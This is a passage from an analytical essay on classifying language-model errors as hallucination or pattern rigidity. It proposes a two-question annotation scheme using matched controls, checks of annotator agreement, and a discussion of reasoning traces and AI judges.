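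The formal definition also covers more than Liu and colleagues intend. If an app hides the reasoning trace and shows only "610 pairs", the user never sees the claim about temporary infertility, but the answer is still a false claim about the puzzle. The definition therefore makes nearly every wrong answer a hallucination, although they say they do not want to use the word so widely.

### Four errors

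The disagreement mostly disappears if the two terms describe different things. "Hallucination" describes how a statement relates to a source or to the world, and "pattern rigidity" describes how an error arose, so one error can be an example of both. The rabbit answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, and it is also rigid if the familiar puzzle led the model to that contradiction.

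*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) treats hallucination as a symptom of reasoning without a clearly defined model of the problem, rather than defining it by its relation to a source. Under that definition, a good deal of pattern rigidity would count as hallucination, and the distinction between the two would be much less useful.

Four examples show how the two terms combine. The citation and the wrong sum are invented for illustration.

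| Error | Hallucination? | Pattern rigidity? |
|---|---|---|
| A model quotes the right inequality but gives 16 as the minimum when x is fixed at 1 | Only if the final answer counts as a claim | Yes, if the model passes a matched control |
| A legal brief cites a court case that does not exist | Yes | No |
| A model claims that a cuff can take blood pressure on the forehead, so that it can recommend another reading | Yes | Probably, but there is no matched control |
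| A model adds 27 and 35 in base 9 and gets 64 | By some definitions | No |

The inequality comes from the altered problem in which xyz = 2. It gives a lower bound of 16 for x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴. The bound still holds when x is 1, but the expression equals 16 only when x is √2. A model could therefore quote a real rule accurately, invent nothing, and still write a solution in which every line is true except the final answer.

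The invented court case is the standard example of hallucination, and Norman and colleagues mention lawyers whom a court disciplined in 2025 over invented case law. A model may fill in the familiar form of a citation because briefs usually cite a case at that point. That form is right for a brief, and no changed condition makes it wrong, so the error isn't pattern rigidity. If the prompt had said that no court had ever ruled on the question and the model still cited a ruling, the error could be both hallucination and pattern rigidity.

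The forehead cuff comes from the answer to the question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. The claim is false, but without it the model could not have recommended the usual second reading. An evaluator who labels it only as a hallucination might correct the false fact without correcting the habit of recommending a second reading, and the model might then invent another way to take one.

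The correct answer to the sum is 63 and the habitual base-10 answer would be 62, so 64 is a slip. Most people would not call the slip a hallucination, but it fits some definitions. Norman and colleagues' definition includes anything factually incorrect. Kalai and colleagues give miscounted letters as an example of intrinsic hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, though there is only one. If a miscounted letter qualifies, a misadded digit arguably should too.

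Different causes of error need different remedies. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, so the model benefits from answering only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right. This could well stop a model from guessing birthdays, but a model that is 95 per cent confident that the rabbits will multiply would still answer.

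### Does the error repeat?

Evaluators usually have to infer the cause of an error from the output. One possible test is to ask the model the same question many times. A model that is guessing should give different wrong answers, while one following a template should keep giving the same wrong answer.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this kind of consistency. They divide a model's error into two parts:

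error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the sum of squared differences from the correct answer. Hägele and colleagues tried this version of the measure and two others. Three models might score as follows.

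| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last row shows why this measure is not quite suited to detecting a template. The model's answers are scattered, but most of its error still counts as bias because it never answers A. Even a model that picked at random from the 364 wrong birthdays would score only about 0.5. A more direct test is to count how often the most common wrong answer appears and check whether the template gives that answer.

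Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The more a model reasoned, the more of its error came from variance. This was also true of repeated attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but less consistent in their errors.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on standard science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, not on problems altered to resemble famous ones. Most of these standard questions probably have no famous counterpart that would lead a model to one particular wrong answer. Their finding therefore need not conflict with ReasoningTrap, where longer reasoning was associated with a drift towards the familiar solution.

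Hallucinations can be systematic too. Kalai and colleagues note that models can copy common misconceptions from their training text, and a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found a different recurring error when they gave six reasoning models puzzles in which the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The models tended to invent connections that the prompt did not mention. They did this at several levels of difficulty and with different cover stories, and the invented connections appeared to account for a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers. These connections don't seem to have come from any well-known network, so this looks like systematic hallucination without pattern rigidity.

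A rigid error can also appear in only some runs. On the altered round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the condition about order in only a few. A repeated error is some evidence that the model is following a template, especially if the repeated answer is the familiar one, but models can also repeat hallucinations.

### Does the right document cure it?

Another test is to give the model a document that contains the right information and ask again. The document should help if the model made something up because it lacked a fact, but it should make little difference if the model already had the deciding detail and overrode it.

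The test works reasonably well for simple facts. Liu and colleagues explain that retrieving documents changes the information available to the model, so it helps most when the answer is a fact that someone has written down. It helps less when the model has to infer the answer. A model can also misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and its training. The summary that says revenue beat expectations is a hallucination that occurred with the right document already in the prompt.

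*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests that missing information is a shrinking part of the problem. It applies Liu and colleagues' definition to artificial environments, including chess, where a program can check whether each claim is true. The best models made almost no mistakes about what they could observe directly, but they still made mistakes about what they had observed earlier and what would happen next. Showing a model its earlier observations again might correct mistakes about them, but a missing document can't explain a wrong prediction about a chess move.

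A document can also correct a rigid error. A manual stating that no cuff works on the forehead would correct the false assumption behind the blood pressure routine. Repeating the words "permanently infertile" might also correct an error that counts as rigid only on the broad reading.

The test gives a clear result in one situation, when the original prompt left out the deciding fact and adding it corrects the answer. The first error was then not pattern rigidity, because the model had no information about the changed condition.

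### Does removing the familiar wording cure it?

Replacing the familiar wording is the best of the three tests because it provides a matched control, such as the drawer of gloves in place of the infertile rabbits. But models often change their answers just because the question was rephrased.

A second comparison, using a paraphrase that keeps the rabbits and the months, can help separate the effect of wording from the effect of resemblance to the familiar puzzle. Suppose a model solves the infertile-rabbit puzzle in 30 per cent of runs. If it solves the paraphrase in 35 per cent and the glove version in 95, the resemblance is probably causing the failures. If it solves the paraphrase in 90 per cent, the failures are mostly due to the original phrasing.

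An error that persists after the wording changes may still be a case of pattern rigidity. A model that has learned to associate a method with a certain arrangement of equations could recognise that arrangement even after someone renames all the variables, because this control removes the familiar words but leaves the equations' structure intact.

An error can be a hallucination even if a fix for it succeeds. In the example about the Olympics on Mars, replacing the Olympics with an invented tournament would probably make the model answer from the document, since it would have no remembered location to give instead. That would help explain the error, but the original answer, "Paris", would still contradict the document, so Bang and colleagues would still call it an intrinsic hallucination.

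### Neighbouring errors and existing categories

Jang and colleagues also distinguish rigidity from sensitivity to a prompt's wording, and this distinction is much clearer. A model is sensitive to wording if its answer changes when the prompt is reworded, even though the correct answer stays the same, and rigid if it keeps to the old solution when the correct answer changes.

Failure to follow instructions is a wider category than pattern rigidity. A model that writes 80 words when asked for 50 has failed to follow an instruction but has not necessarily applied a familiar solution. A model that gives the Tower of Hanoi solution after reading "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" has done both. Lack of skill also differs from pattern rigidity, and a matched control can detect it.

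Existing classifications divide these errors differently. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, sorts failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be informal, formal or embodied, and embodied reasoning involves physical interaction. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and appear across many tasks, application-specific ones appear in particular fields, and robustness failures appear when small changes to a task produce inconsistent results.

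The closest match to pattern rigidity in the survey is weak "inhibitory control", a psychology term for the ability to suppress a default response when the situation calls for another. Song and colleagues write that models often stick to learned patterns "even when contexts shift". They list this as a fundamental failure of informal reasoning, next to poor cognitive flexibility, or difficulty adapting to new rules. But the same error could also go elsewhere in the survey, because an altered competition problem belongs to formal reasoning, and a model that solves the original but fails the altered version also fits their description of a robustness failure.

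Kalai and colleagues' theory also covers such errors, under "distribution shift", which means that a prompt differs substantially from the training text. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, but a model has probably seen this well-known riddle many times. A better example would be to ask about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead, because a model that says they weigh the same has answered the usual riddle instead.

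Other schemes class errors of this kind as hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Lei Huang and others that divides hallucinations into two main types. One of these, "faithfulness hallucination", includes output that is inconsistent with the user's instructions or the context, or logically inconsistent with itself. Under that scheme, treating "permanently infertile" as a mistake would be a faithfulness hallucination, whatever its cause.

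*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) sorts errors in proofs into two main categories, logical errors and hallucinations. Hallucinations include adding unsupported assumptions, leaving out or contradicting a given constraint, and reasoning about "an irrelevant or narrower problem". The last of these is close to a description of pattern rigidity. Logical errors include overgeneralisation and unsupported inferences, so the error of the model that gives 16 as the minimum could fit either category.

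This makes one of the study's findings hard to interpret. A general instruction to reason step by step somewhat reduced logical errors but increased hallucinations. The extra hallucinations might be invented assumptions, or they might be cases in which the model used the extra steps to work on a more familiar problem. Giving the model relevant mathematical results that researchers had selected for the task reduced both kinds of error. That doesn't settle the question, because those results could have filled a gap in the model's knowledge or kept it from using the wrong method.

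## Labelling pattern rigidity in annotated evaluations

There is no established way to label pattern rigidity in a model's output. The scheme proposed here combines methods researchers already use for other errors, and nobody has tested the combination.

### Two separate questions

One output can be both a hallucination and a case of pattern rigidity, so annotators shouldn't have to pick a single error type from a list. They answer two questions about each output instead:

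1. Does it contain a statement that is false, or that the given material doesn't support?
2. Does the solution follow a template for a different problem?

The possible answers to each question are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and two "yes" answers give the label "both". The question about statements covers everything the output presents as a fact or a reason, except its final answer or recommendation. Without that exception, every wrong answer would count as a false statement.

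An annotator who answers "yes" to the question about templates must write down three things: the name of the familiar original, the changed condition quoted from the material, and the passage where the output departs from that condition. An annotator who only feels that an answer is formulaic can't supply these and should answer "cannot tell".

Marking the passage that shows rigidity is a form of span annotation, in which annotators mark the exact words that contain an error and assign them a category. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models' span annotations with people's. On a small development set, leaving detailed guidelines out of the prompt lowered the match with human annotations from 0.16 to 0.09 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DeepSeek-R1, where 1 is a perfect match. Not asking the models for a reason made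 little difference. Written reasons may therefore not make labels more accurate, but they do let a second person check them. The low scores also suggest that annotators will agree on whether an output is rigid more often than on exactly which words show it.

### A contract with an unusual notice clause

Many service contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice to leave. Suppose a contract contains this clause instead: "This agreement ends on 31 December unless the Customer gives written notice of renewal at least 60 days before that date." The client wants to keep the service for another year and asks what to do. It must give written notice of renewal by 1 November. If it does nothing, as it could under the usual clause, it will lose the service.

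The table shows three invented wrong answers and their labels.

| Answer | False or unsupported statement? | Template for a different problem? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agreement renews automatically, so the client need not act." | Yes | Yes | Both |
| "The agreement ends on 31 December unless the client gives notice of renewal. Since the client wants to stay, it should send nothing." | No | Yes | Pattern rigidity |
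| "The clause requires 90 days' notice of renewal, so the client must write by 2 October." | Yes | No | Hallucination |

For the answer that claims automatic renewal, the annotator first checks each statement against the contract. "The agreement renews automatically" contradicts the clause, so the annotator answers "yes" to the question about statements. The annotator then names the familiar original (a contract with automatic renewal), quotes the changed condition ("ends on 31 December unless"), and marks "renews automatically" as the point of departure. Because all three entries are present, the annotator also answers "yes" to the question about templates.

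The answer that tells the client to "send nothing" describes the clause correctly and contains no false statement. Its advice would be right under automatic renewal but is wrong here. The annotator names the same original, quotes the same words and marks "it should send nothing". The answer also fits the strict reading of pattern rigidity, because it states the condition and then gives advice that ignores it.

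The answer with the October deadline uses a 90-day period, but the clause says 60 days. The answer doesn't follow the automatic-renewal template, because it tells the client to send a notice of renewal, which nobody would need to do if renewal were automatic. Perhaps the 90 days come from some other standard form, but an annotator has to name that form to justify a "yes".

If a model had replied only "Nothing", the reply would match the automatic-renewal template, but nothing in it would show how the model reached that answer, and a guess would look the same. The right label would be "cannot tell", at least until the evaluators had run the model on other questions.

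### Confirming the label with matched controls

Even a well-supported "yes" is provisional, because a single output can't show that the model would have succeeded without the familiar wording. A matched control tests this by posing the same problem without that wording. For the contract, it might describe a museum that will return a borrowed painting on 31 December unless the curator writes at least 60 days earlier to ask to keep it. The evaluator would then ask the model what the curator must do, and by when, if she wants to keep the painting.

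Suppose evaluators write 60 sets of this kind, each with a familiar original, an altered version and a matched control. A model solves 50 originals, 30 altered versions and 46 controls. The altered versions and controls have the same logic, so the gap of 16 between them, about 27 percentage points, estimates how often the familiar wording caused the model to fail. The gap of four between originals and controls must have other causes. The model may have memorized some of the originals, or the reversed rule may be slightly harder to apply than the usual one. An evaluator who compared the altered versions only with the originals would find a gap of 20 and attribute all of it to rigidity.

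The totals hide which items the model failed, so it helps to compare each altered version with its own control.

| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Control solved | 28 | 18 |
| Control failed | 2 | 12 |

Only the 18 items where the model solved the control but failed the altered version are candidates for pattern rigidity. The 12 it failed in both forms may have been too hard for it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 16 runs from about 8 to 24, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The gap of four between originals and controls could easily be due to chance.

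Annotators still need to label the 18 candidates, because a model can fail an altered version without using the familiar solution. If 14 of the 18 wrong answers use it and the other four contain unrelated errors, only the 14 count as pattern rigidity.

A model can also give the familiar answer for reasons other than pattern rigidity. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, physicians first saw a case of one disease and later diagnosed similar-looking cases of other diseases. The researchers counted how often the physicians wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease. They also recognised that overlapping symptoms might lead a physician who had never seen the earlier case to the same wrong diagnosis. For example, a physician could mistake coeliac disease for inflammatory bowel disease without having just read about the latter. Evaluators of language models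 can allow for this by counting the equivalent mistake on the controls. A model that often tells the curator to do nothing has trouble with the logic of the deadline, whether or not it has read many contracts.

### How well annotators agree

If two annotators label the same outputs and often disagree, the counts mean little. The simplest check is the share of outputs on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

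kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the question about templates for 200 outputs, and neither uses "cannot tell".

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 40 | 18 |
| Ana: no | 12 | 130 |

Ana and Ben agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85 per cent. Ana says "yes" 29 per cent of the time and Ben 26 per cent. If they had answered at random at these rates, they would both have said "yes" in 0.29 × 0.26, or 7.5 per cent of cases, and both "no" in 0.71 × 0.74, or 52.5 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 60 per cent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62, which means they achieved 62 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

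Kappa drops quickly when an error is rare. If Ana and Ben had agreed on only five yeses and 165 noes, with the same 30 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85 per cent, but kappa would be about 0.17. Pattern rigidity is probably rare in ordinary work, so evaluators should publish the whole table, not just the percentage.

Two studies give an idea of what labelling can achieve. *The Riddle Riddle* classified each response as inventive, literal or ambiguous. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed MAST, a list of 14 ways in which systems of cooperating language models fail. In each of three rounds, three people labelled five records of such systems at work and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The researchers then had a language model apply the same list.

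| Study | Whose labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *The Riddle Riddle* | A person and an AI judge, on models' responses | 0.81–0.83 |
| *The Riddle Riddle* | Two people, on people's responses | 0.77–0.78 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Three people | 0.88 |
| Cemri and colleagues | People and an AI judge without examples | 0.58 |
| Cemri and colleagues | People and an AI judge with examples | 0.77 |
| Cemri and colleagues | People and an AI judge, on systems new to the study | 0.79 |

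The riddle figures do not show that an AI judge is more consistent than a person, because the two pairs of labellers worked on different responses. Deciding whether somebody has looked for a trick is also easier than naming a familiar original and finding where the new version differs. The 0.88 for MAST comes from people who had discussed the definitions over 15 records, and new annotators working from the written definitions alone might agree less.

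The procedure is still worth copying. Annotators of pattern rigidity could label a small batch, compare their written entries, and tighten the instructions before labelling the rest. Worked examples seem important for an AI judge, given the rise from 0.58 to 0.77. Researchers still use MAST. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the main type of failure, but this figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with the kappas.

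### Ambiguous items

Annotators sometimes disagree because an item has two defensible answers. Fascendini and colleagues noticed only while coding the responses that some of their questions had a second valid answer. The same could happen with the contract. If another clause said the agreement "continues until either party ends it", a model that told the client to do nothing might be relying on that clause rather than on a template.

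Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to separate ambiguous items from model errors. They studied models that label educational data on ordered scales, for instance by rating how grammatical a learner's sentence is. Two graduate students who had not helped to write the answer key labelled a small sample, 40 items per task, using the same instructions as the model. Xu and colleagues treat the students' errors as a sign of how ambiguous the task is. If people make a certain type of error at rate h and the model makes it at rate m, then

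error due to the task = m × h ÷ (h + m),

and the rest of m is the model's own. Suppose people are one level off in 10 per cent of cases and the model in 30 per cent. The formula attributes 7.5 points of the model's 30 to the task and 22.5 to the model.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the improvement was in the share due to the model itself. The share due to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the two models, which Xu and colleagues take as support for their method. But the formula produces much of this stability by itself. If the error rate of the model in the example fell from 30 to 20 per cent, the share due to the task would fall only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula also uses overall rates, so it would give the same result if the people and the model had made their mistakes on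 entirely different items.

Xu and colleagues tested the method only on ordered scales with one label per item. The two questions about rigidity and hallucination meet neither condition, so the human test is more useful here than the formula. Evaluators could give the altered versions to a few qualified people who haven't seen the key or any model's output, then compare the results item by item. If these people disagree about what the contract requires, the evaluators should accept both answers or drop the item.

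Xu and colleagues assume that errors shared by people and models come from the task. This assumption needs care, because with pattern rigidity the errors could also come from a shared habit. A lawyer who has read hundreds of automatic-renewal clauses, for example, may misread this one too. One way to check is to point out the clause and ask again. A lawyer who immediately corrects the answer made a mistake, but one who still defends it may have found a real ambiguity.

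### What a reasoning trace can add

A trace containing the sentence "this is probably a standard renewal clause" looks like direct evidence of pattern rigidity. But *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that many developers hide or summarise the raw traces of their deployed models, so annotators often cannot see such evidence. A summary may omit the sentence in which the model dismissed the clause.

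A full trace isn't enough to determine the label either, because the written steps may not have affected the answer. Basu and Chakraborty ran the fullest test of this, removing sentences from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six kinds of task. They call the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer "necessity". When models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, necessity was 0.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 88 per cent for o4-mini. Claude Opus stayed below 15 per cent on all six tasks.

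Low necessity shows that the model could reach the answer without the sentence, but not that the sentence had no effect when the model first answered. The prompt that tested each shortened trace also included the original review, so the model could work out the answer again from the review.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out another explanation, that the steps are redundant. They argue that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1 per cent would imply an implausible 1,000 routes. But the inequality sets a maximum for k, not a minimum. Two complete routes would be enough to reduce necessity to zero, because deleting any one sentence would leave the other route intact.

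The high figures have problems too. When o4-mini saw the review with only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have matched the original about half the time. Many of these tests probably returned no usable answer, and if the same happened when single sentences were removed, the 88 per cent figure is too high.

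The program that reads the answers can greatly affect the results. In a task of sorting news stories by topic, an early version mistook passing mentions of the word "world" for Claude Opus's answer. Correcting this lowered the model's measured necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent and raised its measured accuracy from 27 to 86 per cent. The study also used only one instruction to think step by step, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that other prompts might give different results.

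Annotators should treat a reasoning trace as supporting evidence. They can quote it as the point of departure, and it may help them tell the strict reading from the broad one, but they should base the case for pattern rigidity on the final output and the matched control. They should also record whether they saw a full trace, a summary or neither. Otherwise, an evaluator comparing two models may find more rigidity in the one whose developer publishes more of its reasoning.

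### Knowing that the answer is wrong

People judge reasoning more harshly once they know it led to a bad result. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a diagnosis and pick out any cognitive biases from a list. In half the accounts, the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been right. The physicians reported 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to chance, between 0.000 and 0.044 for individual biases.

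More recent work found a similar effect on grades. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors scored trainee doctors' decisions from 1 to 10. The case descriptions differed only in a final sentence about the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad.

These results are discouraging for anybody who wants to label errors by their cause. The two-question scheme offers some protection because annotators must quote a condition and a passage, which the physicians apparently did not have to do. Also, unlike in a medical case, the right answer in a contract follows from the text and doesn't depend on later events. But an annotator who has been told that the answer is wrong, and which clause makes it wrong, may still read a template into any ordinary sentence about renewal.

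One precaution is to have annotators read the contract and write down their own answer before they see the model's. Another is to mix correct outputs with wrong ones without saying which are which. A template is by definition wrong for the altered version, so a "yes" to the question about templates on a correct output is nearly always a false alarm. The number of false alarms shows how readily the annotators see templates. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST only to failed runs, which saves work but makes this check impossible.

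### AI judges that share the error

An AI judge can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but it may misapply the same patterns as the model it is judging. If the judge also mistakes the notice clause for an ordinary renewal clause, it will mark "the client need not act" as correct, and the annotators will never see the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in general tests that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was often larger when the judge and the model came from the same company.

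Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

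Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Agreement between AI judges is therefore poor evidence that a label is right. Possible causes of the shared errors include habits learned from similar training text and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data couldn't separate them. In *MAESTRO* (2026), AI judges that received the same outputs and the same definitions of failure attributed some failures to different causes. Such disagreement may only mean that the final output doesn't reveal the cause.

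Giving the judge the correct answer and the changed condition should prevent the simplest version of the shared error, since the judge no longer has to interpret the clause. It may still apply its own idea of what counts as a template, as models that label toxic posts partly keep their own definition of toxicity. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples before using them on new data. For pattern rigidity, that set should include altered versions on which the familiar answer is wrong, because a judge with the same tendency as the model would pass a test made up only of ordinary contracts.
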